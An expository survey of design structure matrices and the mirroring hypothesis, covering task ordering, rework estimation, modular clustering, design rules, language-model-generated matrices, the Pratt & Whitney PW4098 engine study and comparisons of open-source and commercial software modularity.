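Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, collected matrix entries in two ways. For the 34 tasks in developing a powertrain component at General Motors, they started from the company's own process diagrams, whose creators had interviewed staff at many levels. For a car's brake system, they interviewed engineers but not managers, asking which parameters a designer had to know to set another, and built a matrix of more than 100 parameters. They estimate that someone familiar with a whole process needs about a month to build a matrix of 50 elements.

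Dependencies in software take less work to map, because a program can read the code and record which files call which others. The program will miss a dependency that doesn't appear in the code, such as when two programmers have to assume the same unit of measurement.

Each source leaves out something different. The brake engineers described technical links, but some of the most important redesign loops ran through managers, who had to decide what to do when the design couldn't meet a constraint. Process diagrams, by contrast, omit many technical details, and they show how people work now, which may not be how they need to work. The General Motors matrix fell into four blocks that matched the company's four design teams, and Eppinger and colleagues suggest that the teams may have evolved to suit the work. But the matrix came from a description of what those teams already did, so some agreement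 was likely whether or not the teams suited the work.

Recording every link as a plain mark fills the matrix with weak dependencies until nearly every task seems to depend on every other. Eppinger and colleagues therefore grade the links. A link is high if a task can't begin without the information, medium if it can't end without it, and low if people need the information only to check that the results are compatible. They also treat a dependency on vital information as weak if the information is easy to predict, because the designer can start from a good guess.

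### Ordering the tasks and finding the loops

Suppose a company plans six tasks for a new laptop: writing the specification (A), choosing the processor (B), designing the cooling (C), designing the case (D), making the mould for the case (E) and setting the price (F). B depends on A. C depends on B and D. D depends on C, E depends on D, and F depends on B and E.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
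| **A** specification | x | | | | | |
| **B** processor | x | x | | | | |
| **C** cooling | | x | x | x | | |
| **D** case | | | x | x | | |
| **E** mould | | | | x | x | |
| **F** price | | x | | | x | x |

The planner first looks for a task that depends on no others and finds A. Once A is done, B can follow. After B, no task can start because each remaining task depends on another. The planner picks any of them, such as F, and traces its dependencies until a task repeats. F depends on E, E on D, D on C, and C on D, so C and D form a loop, and the planner treats them as one block. The block depends only on B, so it comes next, followed by E and then F. The order is A, B, {C, D}, E, F.

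Two tasks belong to the same block if a chain of dependencies leads from each to the other. Graph theorists call such a block a strongly connected component. Eppinger and colleagues point out that every method finds the same blocks, and that only the order of tasks within a block and the order of tasks that could run in parallel may differ. Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds the blocks quickly, in time proportional to the number of tasks plus dependencies.

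In the brake system, engineers could settle about a third of the parameters almost one after another from the customer's requirements. They then had to settle a block of around 30 together. NASA's model of a spacecraft antenna had over 50 tasks, with a few blocks of 5 to 20 tasks each.

One missing or extra mark can greatly change the blocks. If the interviewer misses that C needs D, the loop disappears and the plan looks like a simple sequence. The cooling engineers then finish on schedule but have to start again when they see the case. If someone mentions that the price limits which processor the company can afford, B now needs F. F needs E, and the chain runs back through D and C to B, so this one mark enlarges the block from two tasks to five. A planner should probably check links from late tasks to early ones especially carefully, because they create the largest loops and connect people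 who may rarely meet.

A planner could also combine C and D into one task, which would make critical-path planning possible again. Eppinger and colleagues object that this hides the difficult part of the project.

### Choosing what to guess first

Someone has to guess an input to start the work inside a loop. Steward calls this *tearing*, because the planner sets one dependency aside. The dependency stays in the matrix, and the guess may turn out to be wrong.

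The laptop engineers can guess the shape of the case and design the cooling first, or guess the cooling and design the case first. Suppose the cooling takes four weeks to design, with a 50% chance that a wrong guess about the case will force the engineers to redo it. The case takes six weeks, with a 20% chance that they will have to redo it. If they redo the first task at most once, starting with the cooling adds an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 weeks of rework, while starting with the case adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 weeks. They should start with the case, although it is the longer task. This agrees with Eppinger and colleagues' advice to begin with the task whose missing information is easiest to predict.

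Larger blocks are harder to order. Ten tasks in one loop have about 3.6 million possible orders. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that finding the order that requires the fewest guesses is NP-complete, so planners generally use approximate methods for large blocks. The order with the fewest guesses may not be the best anyway, since one bad guess can do more harm than three easy ones.

### Estimating the rework in a loop

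In many loops, engineers all work at once and keep sending one another changes. In *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, Smith and Eppinger (1995) estimate how much work this creates. They replace the marks with numbers in a *work transformation matrix*, A. Each entry a_ij is the amount of rework on task *i* caused by one unit of work on task *j*.

The vector u₀ lists the initial work, one unit for each task. Each round of work creates the next round's rework:

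u_(t+1) = A u_t

Adding up all the rounds gives the total:

u₀ + A u₀ + A² u₀ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ u₀

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Take two tasks, with a₁₂ = 0.5 and a₂₁ = 0.4:

| Round | Work on task 1 | Work on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| All rounds | 1.875 | 1.75 |

The formula gives the bottom row directly, as (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.2) = 1.875 and (1 + 0.4)/(1 − 0.2) = 1.75. The 0.2 is the product of the two entries, which is the share of a task's work that returns to it after passing through the other task.

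The total is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1 in magnitude. That magnitude is the factor by which the work shrinks per round in the long run, here √0.2, or about 0.45. For two tasks, the condition is that a₁₂ × a₂₁ is below 1, so the project can still finish if one entry is larger than 1. If a₁₂ rises from 0.5 to 2, the totals become 15 and 7, but at 2.5 the rework continues indefinitely.

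Smith and Eppinger's example is a camera with a shutter, a viewfinder, a body and a film mechanism. Completely redesigning the shutter, for instance, means redoing 30% of the work on the viewfinder. Total work on the four parts is 2.81, 3.76, 3.60 and 2.38 units, respectively. The largest eigenvalue is 0.674, so each later round takes about two-thirds as much work as the one before. The corresponding eigenvector gives each task's share of that remaining work, most of which falls on the viewfinder and body.

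They also report that modest changes to the entries hardly affect which tasks stand out. Multiplying every entry by the same factor doesn't change the eigenvectors. The predicted amount of work is much less stable. If every entry in the camera matrix were 50% higher, the largest eigenvalue would exceed 1, and the model would predict that the camera would never be finished. The method is therefore better at finding the tasks that cause rework than at forecasting how long a project will take.

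Smith and Eppinger then applied it to the 28 coupled parameters of General Motors' brakes. Engineers described each dependency, and the researchers gave it a value of 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05. The parameters with the most repeated work were the vehicle's deceleration rate, at 7.2 units, and the required pedal force, at 5.9. Both belonged to a group that determines stopping distance. General Motors already had a good simulation for stopping distance, so those repetitions were quick.

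The second group included the rotor's width and cooling, and repeating it required slow physical tests. The engineers had previously blamed their delays on noise, pulsation and wear, which are all related to heat. General Motors later started a substantial research effort on thermal models of brakes.

The existing simulation gives the results some outside support, since the company had evidently found stopping distance worth the investment. However, the brake model contained no task times, and Smith and Eppinger did not compare its totals with how many times the engineers actually repeated their work. The model also assumes that people work on every task in every round, that rework is proportional to the previous round's work, and that the proportions never change. The first assumption suits a small team sitting together. Smith and Eppinger acknowledge that the other two are mathematically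 convenient but harder to defend from observation.

### Grouping tasks into teams

A planner who wants to form teams needs a different calculation, because putting more tasks in one team cuts fewer dependencies but makes the team larger. A simple cost function weighs one against the other:

cost = *w* × (number of cut dependencies) + n₁² + n₂² + …

where the *n*s are the sizes of the modules and *w* is the weight of a cut dependency. The squares reflect the number of pairs of tasks in a module, which grows roughly with the square of its size.

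Take an electric bicycle with six parts. The frame, fork and wheels all affect one another, as do the battery, motor and controller. The frame and battery also affect each other, because the battery sits inside the frame. That makes 14 dependencies, counting each direction separately.

| Grouping | Cut dependencies | Sum of squares | Cost if *w* = 0.5 | Cost if *w* = 2 | Cost if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
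| Six separate parts | 14 | 6 | **13** | 34 | 146 |
| Fork and wheels; frame and battery; motor and controller | 8 | 12 | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| Frame, fork and wheels; battery, motor and controller | 2 | 18 | 19 | **22** | 38 |
| One module | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 | **36** |

If *w* is below 1, the best grouping is six separate parts. Between 1 and 9 it is two teams, mechanical and electrical, and above 9 it is a single team. The matrix does not determine *w*, so a consultant who reports that an algorithm found two teams has already assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the penalty for a cut dependency is between 1 and 9. Ethiraj and Levinthal's advice to err towards integration amounts to choosing a high *w*. A firm could try to estimate *w* by comparing how long people take to settle similar questions within a team and between teams.

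The grouping also depends on how the links are scored. In *Integration Analysis of Product Decompositions* (1994), Pimmler and Eppinger studied a Ford climate-control system and scored each pair of components separately for space, energy, information and materials. The scores ran from −2, for an interaction that the designers must prevent, to +2, for one that the product needs. Two parts that harm each other, for example through unwanted heat, still need coordination. A planner therefore has to decide how to combine the four scores, and whether a harmful link is a reason to group two parts or to separate them.

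The groups for front-end air, refrigerant and interior air also overlapped. The condenser, for example, carries refrigerant and sits in the front air stream. Overlapping groups describe the product well, but a firm that wants one team responsible for each part still has to decide which team gets the shared ones.

Some elements, which engineers often call *buses*, are linked to nearly everything and fit no group. If the bicycle also has a wiring harness that affects and depends on every other part, the cost at *w* = 2 is 41 whether the harness goes in the mechanical team or the electrical team, and it is 47 if the harness is left on its own. Whichever team gets the harness still has to deal with all three of the other team's parts. Engineers usually do better to take such an element out before grouping the rest, and make someone responsible for it across all the teams.

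#### Methods without an explicit weight

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan's *modularity* score (2004), from the study of networks, has no *w* to set. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share expected if the links were random but every element kept its number of links:

Q = Σ [ L_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

L is the total number of links, L_s is the number inside group *s*, and d_s is the number of link ends attached to that group. The bicycle has seven links, counting each mutual link once. Grouping the tasks into mechanical and electrical teams scores 0.36, grouping them into three pairs scores 0.08, and keeping them in a single module scores 0.

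The missing weight is built into the formula. If the company adds a trailer to the same matrix, with 18 links among its own parts and none to the bicycle, the total rises to 25 links. Merging the bicycle's two groups now raises the bicycle's share of the score slightly, from 0.2008 to 0.2016, even though the bicycle hasn't changed. The size of the whole matrix therefore affects how finely the method divides each part of it, an effect that Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy described in 2007 as the *resolution limit*.

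Description-length methods choose the grouping that allows the shortest accurate description of the matrix. Yu, Yassine and Goldberg developed one for design structure matrices in *An Information Theoretic Method for Developing Modular Architectures Using Genetic Algorithms* (2007). In a simple version, the description lists each group's size and members, then any exceptions to the rule that all parts within a group are linked and no others are. Naming one of six parts or giving a group's size takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. Each exception takes about 6.2 bits to give its row, its column and whether the mark is extra or missing. Describing the matrix takes 33 bits with the two teams, 73 with the three pairs and 117 with the single module. Planners can extend the code to describe a bus or an overlapping group, but the choice of code then plays the same role as *w*.

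Whichever score is used, checking every grouping soon becomes impossible as the number of parts grows. Six parts can form 203 groupings, and 20 parts can form about 52 trillion. Ulrik Brandes and colleagues proved in 2008 that maximizing modularity is NP-complete. Programs therefore use methods such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts some that worsen the score early on, to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre grouping. These methods usually find good groupings but can't guarantee the best, so it helps to run them several times and see which boundaries recur.

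### Using language models to build and rearrange matrices

A matrix of 50 elements has 2,450 cells off the diagonal, and researchers have tried filling them in with language models instead of interviews. An early attempt, *Using a Large Language Model to generate a Design Structure Matrix* (2023), reproduced 357 of the 462 entries (77.3%) in a published matrix of a diesel engine. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many cells were marked, because a blank matrix would have matched more entries if fewer than 105 were.

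The same problem affects later scores, which are much higher. *Retrieving asymmetrical indirect links through large language models* tested the method with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all old models now. Llama 3 reached a mean accuracy of 0.991, and neither it nor GPT-4o produced any false marks. But a planner also needs to know the *recall*, the share of real dependencies that the model finds, because an engineer can see a false mark and object to it, but nothing alerts them to a missing one.

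More recent work uses harder tests. *Retrieval Augmented (Knowledge Graph), and Large Language Model-Driven Design Structure Matrix (DSM)* (Bank and Herber, 2026) tests a language model supplied with relevant passages from documents on a power screwdriver and a small satellite. In one task, the model finds the links between listed components. In the other, it must also identify the components, which is closer to what a team faces at the start of a project. *Auto-DSM Under the Lens* (Potters and Hofman, 2026) proposes a standard way to evaluate matrices that models generate from structured technical documents, without access to the model's inner workings.

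*Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool based on GPT-5.4 that picks out written requirements that seem to depend on each other, which engineers then examine. Checking this smaller set saves them work, but they may never look at a pair the tool misses. Such methods can also give different answers on different runs, according to the paper. Repeating the run and keeping every pair found at least once would reduce omissions but increase false alarms.

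Most of these tests need a reference matrix built by people, so a model can score well even if it misses the same dependencies the original interviewers missed. If the reference was published, it may also have been in the model's training data. A better test would use the model's matrix to plan a new project and then count the dependencies that surprised the engineers.

Language models can also rearrange a finished matrix. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization of Design Structure Matrix* (Jiang, Xie and Luo, 2025) applies them to reordering, and *Design Structure Matrix Modularization with Large Language Models* (Jiang and Luo, 2026) applies them to grouping. The argument for using them is that simulated annealing uses only the pattern of marks, while a language model can also use what it knows about the engineering. The results are easier to check than a generated matrix,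 because a program can count the guesses an order requires or score a grouping. The engineering knowledge may also be a disadvantage, because a model that recognizes the parts of a car might suggest the usual departments. Eppinger and colleagues warn that the best division may not follow the traditional subsystems.

### Removing a dependency with a design rule

A company can change the dependencies in its matrix by adding a task. In the six-task plan, a new task R, placed after B, could set the space available for the cooling system, much as the heat limit let two laptop teams work separately. The cooling system and the case would then both depend on R but not on each other, so two teams could design them in parallel. If the company deleted the two marks without agreeing on the space, the plan would look simpler, but the two designs would still depend on each other.

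The work transformation matrix can show how much work the agreement saves. Suppose the camera's designers fix the film mechanism's dimensions early, so that work on the mechanism no longer causes rework on the body. That changes one entry in the matrix from 0.5 to 0. If the four tasks initially take equally long, total work falls from 12.5 units to 9.3. The agreement is worthwhile if reaching it takes less than about three units of work and it doesn't make the camera much worse.

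Eppinger and colleagues describe two suppliers that developed nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors. One designed the casing, wiring and optics together, and needed five to ten rounds and up to six months before it could prepare its first prototype. The other left the wiring out at first and accepted an untidy prototype, which took two rounds and a few weeks. The faster firm also ended up with the better product. Eppinger and colleagues attribute this to the fact that its casing and optics designers already knew the basic constraints of the wiring, and that the wiring was easy to revise before the second prototype. The firms may have differed in many other ways, but the case shows why it matters which dependency is set aside at first, since the wiring affected the casing and optics much less than they affected it.

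In software, the best-known argument for removing dependencies this way is *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), by the computer scientist David Parnas. He compared two designs for a program that makes an alphabetical index. The first had a module for each step, such as reading the lines, rearranging their words and sorting them. Every step used the same format for storing lines in memory, so changing that format meant changing nearly every module. In the second design, one module handled storage and the others could reach the lines only through a fixed set of functions, so a programmer could change the format without touching the other modules. Parnas called this *information hiding*, and recommended that each module hide a difficult design decision, or one likely to change, from the others. He also acknowledged that the second design could run much more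 slowly if every use of a function required an ordinary subroutine call.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark extended the idea to whole industries in *Design Rules* (2000), with IBM's System/360 computers as a central example. A *design rule* is a choice fixed in advance for all the modules, and each module's designers decide everything the rules don't cover. Baldwin and Clark's main argument that modularity is worth the effort is that separate modules give a firm more options. Suppose a redesign of a whole product changes its value by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of σ. The firm keeps the redesign only if it is an improvement, so it gains 0.4σ on average. If four independent modules each contribute a quarter of the variance, each module's redesign has a standard deviation of σ/2 and an average gain of 0.2σ. The firm can keep or reject each one separately, so its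 total average gain is 0.8σ. In general, *j* modules multiply the gain by √*j*.

Each additional module adds a smaller gain. The fourth adds about 0.11σ and the twenty-sixth only 0.04σ, but each one needs its own experiments and tests, and rules that keep it independent. Writing those rules first requires understanding the dependencies, which is difficult for a new kind of product.

Fixing the rules early can also prevent better designs. If task R allows too much space for cooling, the laptop will be thicker than necessary, and neither team has the authority to change that. If it allows too little, the company has to change the rule, redesign both the cooling and the case, and perhaps make a new mould.

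## Why organizations and their products resemble each other

A planner can use a design structure matrix to fit teams to the dependencies, but in many companies the teams exist before the design. Even then, products often resemble the organizations that make them, as with the General Motors matrix whose four blocks matched the company's four design teams. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) call this resemblance *mirroring* and review the research on it in *The mirroring hypothesis*.

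The mirroring hypothesis predicts that two matrices will have marks in the same cells. One is the interaction matrix of the product. The other has the same rows and columns, but a mark in it means that the people responsible for the two elements have a tie, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or the same employer. For the laptop, the engineers choosing the processor and the fan should have a tie, but those choosing the screen and the fan need not, because the screen and the fan don't affect each other.

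People use the hypothesis to make three claims: that organizations and products correspond, that one causes the other, and that correspondence improves results. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others. For example, a firm's teams could match its product perfectly because they never considered a better product that would have needed different teams.

### Two directions of cause

The computer scientist Melvin Conway made the best-known causal argument in *How do committees invent?* (1968). Before managers can assign design work, they need a rough idea of the system's parts. They form a group for each part, and people then communicate mostly within their groups. Two parts rarely work together by luck, so their designers must agree on an interface. If two groups never communicate, the organization can't pursue any design that needs a working connection between their parts. The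 parts may still affect each other in unplanned ways, for example through heat, and the product may then fail.

Conway concluded that organizing a design team already amounts to making design decisions. He applied this beyond computer systems, and one of his examples is a public transport network. He also applied it to staffing. By his argument, two people working for a year would design a different system from a hundred people working for a week, even though accountants may treat the two as resources of equal value, because he assumes that the two groups can't work in the same organizational structure.

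Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because he hadn't proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* then published it, and Fred Brooks later named the idea "Conway's Law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*. The rejection had some basis. Conway's example was a research organization with eight people that had to write compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) for two programming languages. Five people wrote a COBOL compiler that ran in five phases, and three wrote an ALGOL compiler that ran in three. However, the organization had divided the staff after estimating how difficult each compiler would be to write. The harder compiler might have needed more phases no matter who wrote it, in which case the technical problem shaped both the team and the design.

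Thompson had argued for that opposite direction a year earlier, with managers building the organization around the tasks. He thought people with strongly interdependent tasks should work together because they need to communicate, and because they are more likely to come into conflict and need a common superior to settle it. Colfer and Baldwin found no evidence that Thompson and Conway knew of each other.

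They observe that management scholars tend to treat the technology as given and the organization as something to design, while engineers tend to do the reverse. Both can change with some effort, so comparing the two matrices at a single moment can't show which shaped the other. The order in which they changed is better evidence. Seven of the studies in their review followed whole industries to see whether technology and organization corresponded. In all seven, a more modular product design appeared first, and the industry then broke up into more specialized firms. This fits Thompson's direction better than Conway's, though something else, such as a growing market, could have encouraged both changes.

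### Mirroring as a way to save attention

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring by the limits on people's attention. In a project with 54 teams, the number that designed the components of a jet engine discussed below, each team would spend over 26 hours a week in meetings if every pair of teams met for half an hour a week. With mirroring, each team would spend about five hours, because it would meet only the ten or so teams whose components affected its own, where problems are most likely to arise.

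An organization can come to resemble its product without anyone planning it, even if no manager has ever seen an interaction matrix. People who keep running into the same problem start talking to each other, and contacts that serve no purpose lapse. Over time, the pattern of communication comes to match the product.

The explanation also implies limits to the hypothesis. One person can understand a simple product, so its makers have little need for mirroring. If people understand a dependency well, they can write a rule for it and stop discussing it, as the laptop teams did with the heat limit. Colfer and Baldwin therefore apply the hypothesis to dependencies where one person must still predict what another will do.

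That restriction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If two teams never talk about a dependency, a researcher can say afterwards that the teams already understood it. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide which dependencies are still unsettled before looking at who talks to whom.

### What 142 studies found

In 2009, Colfer and Baldwin searched 19 journals and a guide to computing literature for studies. Their search terms combined words such as "modularity" with "division of labor", "organizational structure" or "open source". They removed theoretical work, experiments and simulations, followed references to further studies, and dropped those with too little data on either the technology or the organization. This left 103 studies, and they added 39 newer ones in 2015.

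They classified 68 of the 142 as descriptive, meaning that the study looked for correspondence without judging performance. The results were:

| Setting | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Within firms | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
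| **All involving firms** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** | **50** |
| Open collaborative projects | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) | 18 |

Mirroring is therefore common where firms are involved and much less common in open projects, most of which produced software. Across both groups, 59% of the descriptive studies found full mirroring.

*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2010), an earlier version of the review, covered 102 studies and reported support in 69% of them. This figure isn't comparable with the later 70%, because it includes open projects and doesn't separate studies of correspondence from studies of performance. Counting all 142 studies in the later review the same way gives full support in 53%, or 77% if partial support is included. The later review isn't an independent check either, because nearly three-quarters of its studies come from the first search.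 However, Colfer and Baldwin analyzed the newer studies separately before pooling them and found the results broadly consistent.

Counting studies this way gives a case study of one product the same weight as a statistical analysis of hundreds. It also treats different measurements as equivalent, such as how often engineers talk and whether a car maker buys or makes a part. Studies using either measure can find mirroring, but a firm can outsource its most separable parts and still have engineers who don't talk to the colleagues their work depends on.

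The percentages also don't measure how strong the correspondence is. If mirroring were equally strong in every firm, but each study was so small that it had only a 70% chance of detecting it, about 30% of the studies would appear to contradict the hypothesis. The percentages could also overstate support, because researchers who find no pattern may not publish. Colfer and Baldwin acknowledge that their classification was subjective. The gap between firms and open projects is too large to dismiss easily, but a difference of a few percentage points between two kinds of firm study means little.

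### Interfaces and conversations in a jet engine

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) examines how close the correspondence is in a single project, the development of the PW4098, a Pratt & Whitney aircraft engine. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the combustion chamber. A separate team designed each component, and Pratt & Whitney grouped the teams by system. Six more teams made sure the engine worked as a whole, but Sosa and colleagues left them out of the comparison because those teams dealt with almost all the others.

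Experts on the engine identified 569 interfaces, where one component depended on another to work properly. Sosa and colleagues then surveyed the teams about which others they had asked for technical information, and counted 423 such interactions. Both counts are directional, so the 54 teams form 2,862 ordered pairs:

| | Interface | No interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams interacted** | 349 | 74 |
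| **Teams did not interact** | 220 | 2,219 |

The two matrices agree in 90% of the cells, but most of the matching cells are empty in both, and two unrelated matrices with the same numbers of marks would agree in about 71%. Comparing pairs with and without an interface is more informative. Teams interacted across 61% of the interfaces, compared with 3% of the pairs with no interface. The correspondence is strong, but teams did not directly discuss 39% of the known interfaces.

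In a supplement, Sosa and colleagues report that teams had matching interactions for 81% of the 231 interfaces within groups, but for only 48% of the 338 interfaces between groups. The rate fell to 36% when the two components belonged to different *modular* systems, which have interfaces with only a few neighbouring systems. It was 54% when at least one component belonged to a system spread throughout the engine, such as the external pipes and controls.

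Overall, teams discussed 72% of strong interfaces and 53% of weak ones. Between groups, the figures were 54% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the test Sosa and colleagues used, though it may still be real. Nearly half of the strong interfaces between groups were not discussed, and engineers said in later interviews that they had taken many of these to be weak. Within groups, teams sometimes didn't talk directly because they got the information through a third team. Sosa and colleagues found no sign that the integration teams passed on information in this way between groups.

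One of their statistical results seems to contradict the rest. After allowing for the general tendency of teams to talk within their groups, they found that interfaces and interactions were more closely associated between groups than within them. The reason becomes clearer if the pairs without an interface are included. The right-hand column here is calculated from their counts:

| | Interacted, if there was an interface | Interacted, if there was none |
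|---|---|---|
| Teams in the same group | 81% | about 22% |
| Teams in different groups | 48% | about 2% |

Teams in the same group often talk whether or not their components depend on each other. Teams in different groups rarely talk without a reason, so an interface between their components increases their chance of talking by a larger factor. Even so, they talk in only 48% of the cases where their components share an interface, and that figure is more useful than the relative increase to a manager worried about missed problems.

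The 220 unmatched interfaces weren't all mistakes. The PW4098 was derived from an earlier engine, so some interfaces may not have changed, and the teams had a written document of requirements for each component. But that document was incomplete. In two cases, teams in different groups followed it without consulting each other and missed loads that passed between their components.

Sosa and colleagues also describe two strong interfaces between modular systems that the teams failed to address. Both oversights led to excessive loads. One damaged parts in early tests, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. Nobody discovered the other until the first engines were in service, which made it much more expensive to fix.

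The 74 interactions without an interface were often useful. Some teams had used their experience with earlier engines to find dependencies that the experts had left out, so some of the apparent misalignment was an error in the interaction matrix, not in the organization. The company later made specific teams responsible for several of these dependencies, including the loads that spread through the engine when a fan blade breaks off.

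### Whether mirroring improves results

The engine study is mainly evidence that organizations and their products resemble each other. The two failures show that missing an interface can have serious consequences, but Sosa and colleagues didn't measure how performance varied with the degree of matching, and they avoid recommending that firms copy their product's structure.

The other 74 studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review do address performance. Four concern open projects, and all four favour mirroring. The results for firms are more mixed:

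| Organization | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partly mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Not mirrored | 13 | 10 |

(Colfer and Baldwin give the total as 64, which leaves out the six mirrored firms that did poorly. The rows add up to 70, as they should if 74 studies include four open projects.)

Mirrored organizations did well in 78% of cases and unmirrored ones in 57%. With only 50 studies across the two groups, a gap this large could arise by chance. The studies also aren't a random sample, because researchers often choose successful firms to learn from them. Colfer and Baldwin suggest this is why no partly mirrored firm appears to have failed.

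In each of the ten unmirrored failures, the firm had divided its work to suit a product it believed was modular, and then ran into dependencies it hadn't known about. The researchers could call the firm unmirrored only because those dependencies had come to light. If the firm had been luckier and its product had worked, they might have classified it as mirrored. Part of the link between poor mirroring and poor performance may therefore arise because failure exposes dependencies.

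A stronger design measures mismatch and performance separately for many parts of one product. Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, did this at a large car maker. They built one network of the links between vehicle subsystems and another of communication within the development organization, then calculated each subsystem's *coordination deficit*, the mismatch between the two networks. Subsystems with larger deficits had more quality problems, as measured by warranty repairs.

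Subsystems of intermediate importance in the network of links had the most problems, while the most and least central ones had fewer. One possible reason is that engineers already watch the most connected subsystems closely, and the least connected ones need little coordination. If so, a firm looking for neglected dependencies should first check the subsystems of intermediate centrality.

The industry website Reliable Plant quotes Wallace Hopp, one of the researchers, as attributing roughly 20% of design problems to inadequate communication, about as many as to individual engineers' mistakes. This suggests the effect is large enough to matter. But a manager can't work out from this share of problems how many repairs would be avoided if two particular teams began to talk.

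Gokpinar and colleagues did not assign engineers to teams at random either. New technology in a subsystem might both cause more breakdowns and leave engineers unsure whom to consult. If so, better communication would prevent only some of the failures. Comparing subsystems within one company does rule out differences between companies, such as their warranty policies, as an explanation.

Car makers also divide work among outside suppliers. In *The Product Quality Impact of Aligning Buyer-Supplier Network Structure and Product Architecture*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Nair (2017) used data on 12 vehicle systems to test how the fit between supplier networks and product structure affects quality and recalls. Because the data cover several car makers, they can show whether a pattern extends beyond one company. However, companies choose suppliers partly for their quality, so it is difficult to separate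 the effect of a well-matched network from that of better suppliers.

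## Tests of mirroring in software

Mirroring is easier to test in software than in jet engines or cars because researchers can extract the dependencies directly from the code. The version history shows who edited each file, and developers' comments and messages record some of what they discussed. Companies and scattered volunteers have also written products that do the same job, such as spreadsheets and operating systems, which gives researchers an unusual chance to compare the two.

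### Propagation cost

Suppose file A calls a function in file B, and B calls one in file C. A change to C may require a change to B, which may in turn require a change to A. This matrix marks both direct and indirect dependencies, and counts each file as reaching itself:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | x | x | x |
| **B** | | x | x |
| **C** | | | x |

Six of the nine cells in the matrix of three files are full. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, call the share of full cells the *propagation cost*. Here it is 67%, so a change to a randomly chosen file could affect two of the three files on average. To find the indirect dependencies in a large product, the researchers multiply the matrix of direct calls by itself repeatedly. The square shows which files are two calls apart, the cube shows which are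 three apart, and so on.

Adding a single call can change the propagation cost a great deal. If C also calls A, the three files form a loop and the propagation cost rises to 100%, with only three direct calls instead of two.

Propagation cost counts possible effects, whether or not they are likely. A product with the stable interfaces Parnas recommended could therefore have a high propagation cost and still be easy to change.

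### Commercial and open-source pairs

MacCormack and colleagues expected volunteers who rarely meet to write more modular products than a paid team in one office. This is a looser version of the mirroring hypothesis. Testing it involves comparing how closely knit an organization is with how interconnected its product is, without checking whether the people who talk to each other work on interdependent files.

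They considered only successful open-source products with at least 300 source files, because many smaller projects have just one or two developers. Companies were reluctant to share their code, so for several commercial products they analyzed the first version that the owner published as open source. Berkeley DB had an open-source licence, but they grouped it with the commercial products because a few developers working closely together wrote it. They matched the products by function and size. Solaris has nearly twice as many files as the Linux version they compared it with, so they added a second pair of operating systems that are similar in size.

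| Product type | Open-source product | Propagation cost | Company or small-team product | Propagation cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | XNU (part of Apple's Mac OS X) | 24.8% | 3.4 |
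| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% | 3.8 |

(The manuscript describes the largest difference as a factor of eight, but MacCormack and colleagues give a factor of six in the published abstract, which agrees with these figures.)

In Solaris, which has 12,080 files, a change to one file could affect about 2,700 on average. In the larger Linux version, with 6,675 files, it could affect about 480.

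The number of direct calls explains only part of the difference. Calls link 1.6% of file pairs in Gnumeric and 1.4% in StarCalc, yet Gnumeric's propagation cost is less than half of StarCalc's. The pattern of dependencies also matters, as it did in Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations. Even the commercial products are fairly modular compared with a random arrangement. If the calls in any of these products were placed at random, nearly every file would reach nearly every other, and the propagation cost would be above 90%.

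All five product types differ in the predicted direction, which would happen only about 3% of the time if either product in a pair were equally likely to be more modular. MacCormack and colleagues also tested the individual files and found significant differences within every pair. However, the files in a product share one architecture, so they aren't independent observations of how an organization affects its product, and the sample for that question is five product types.

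Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source products. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person made almost 40% of its changes and four people made about 70%. In the Apache web server, which has a propagation cost below 1%, the four most active developers made less than 25% of the changes. MacCormack and colleagues take this as further support for the mirroring hypothesis, since Gnumeric's developers were a much smaller and tighter group than those of a typical open-source project.

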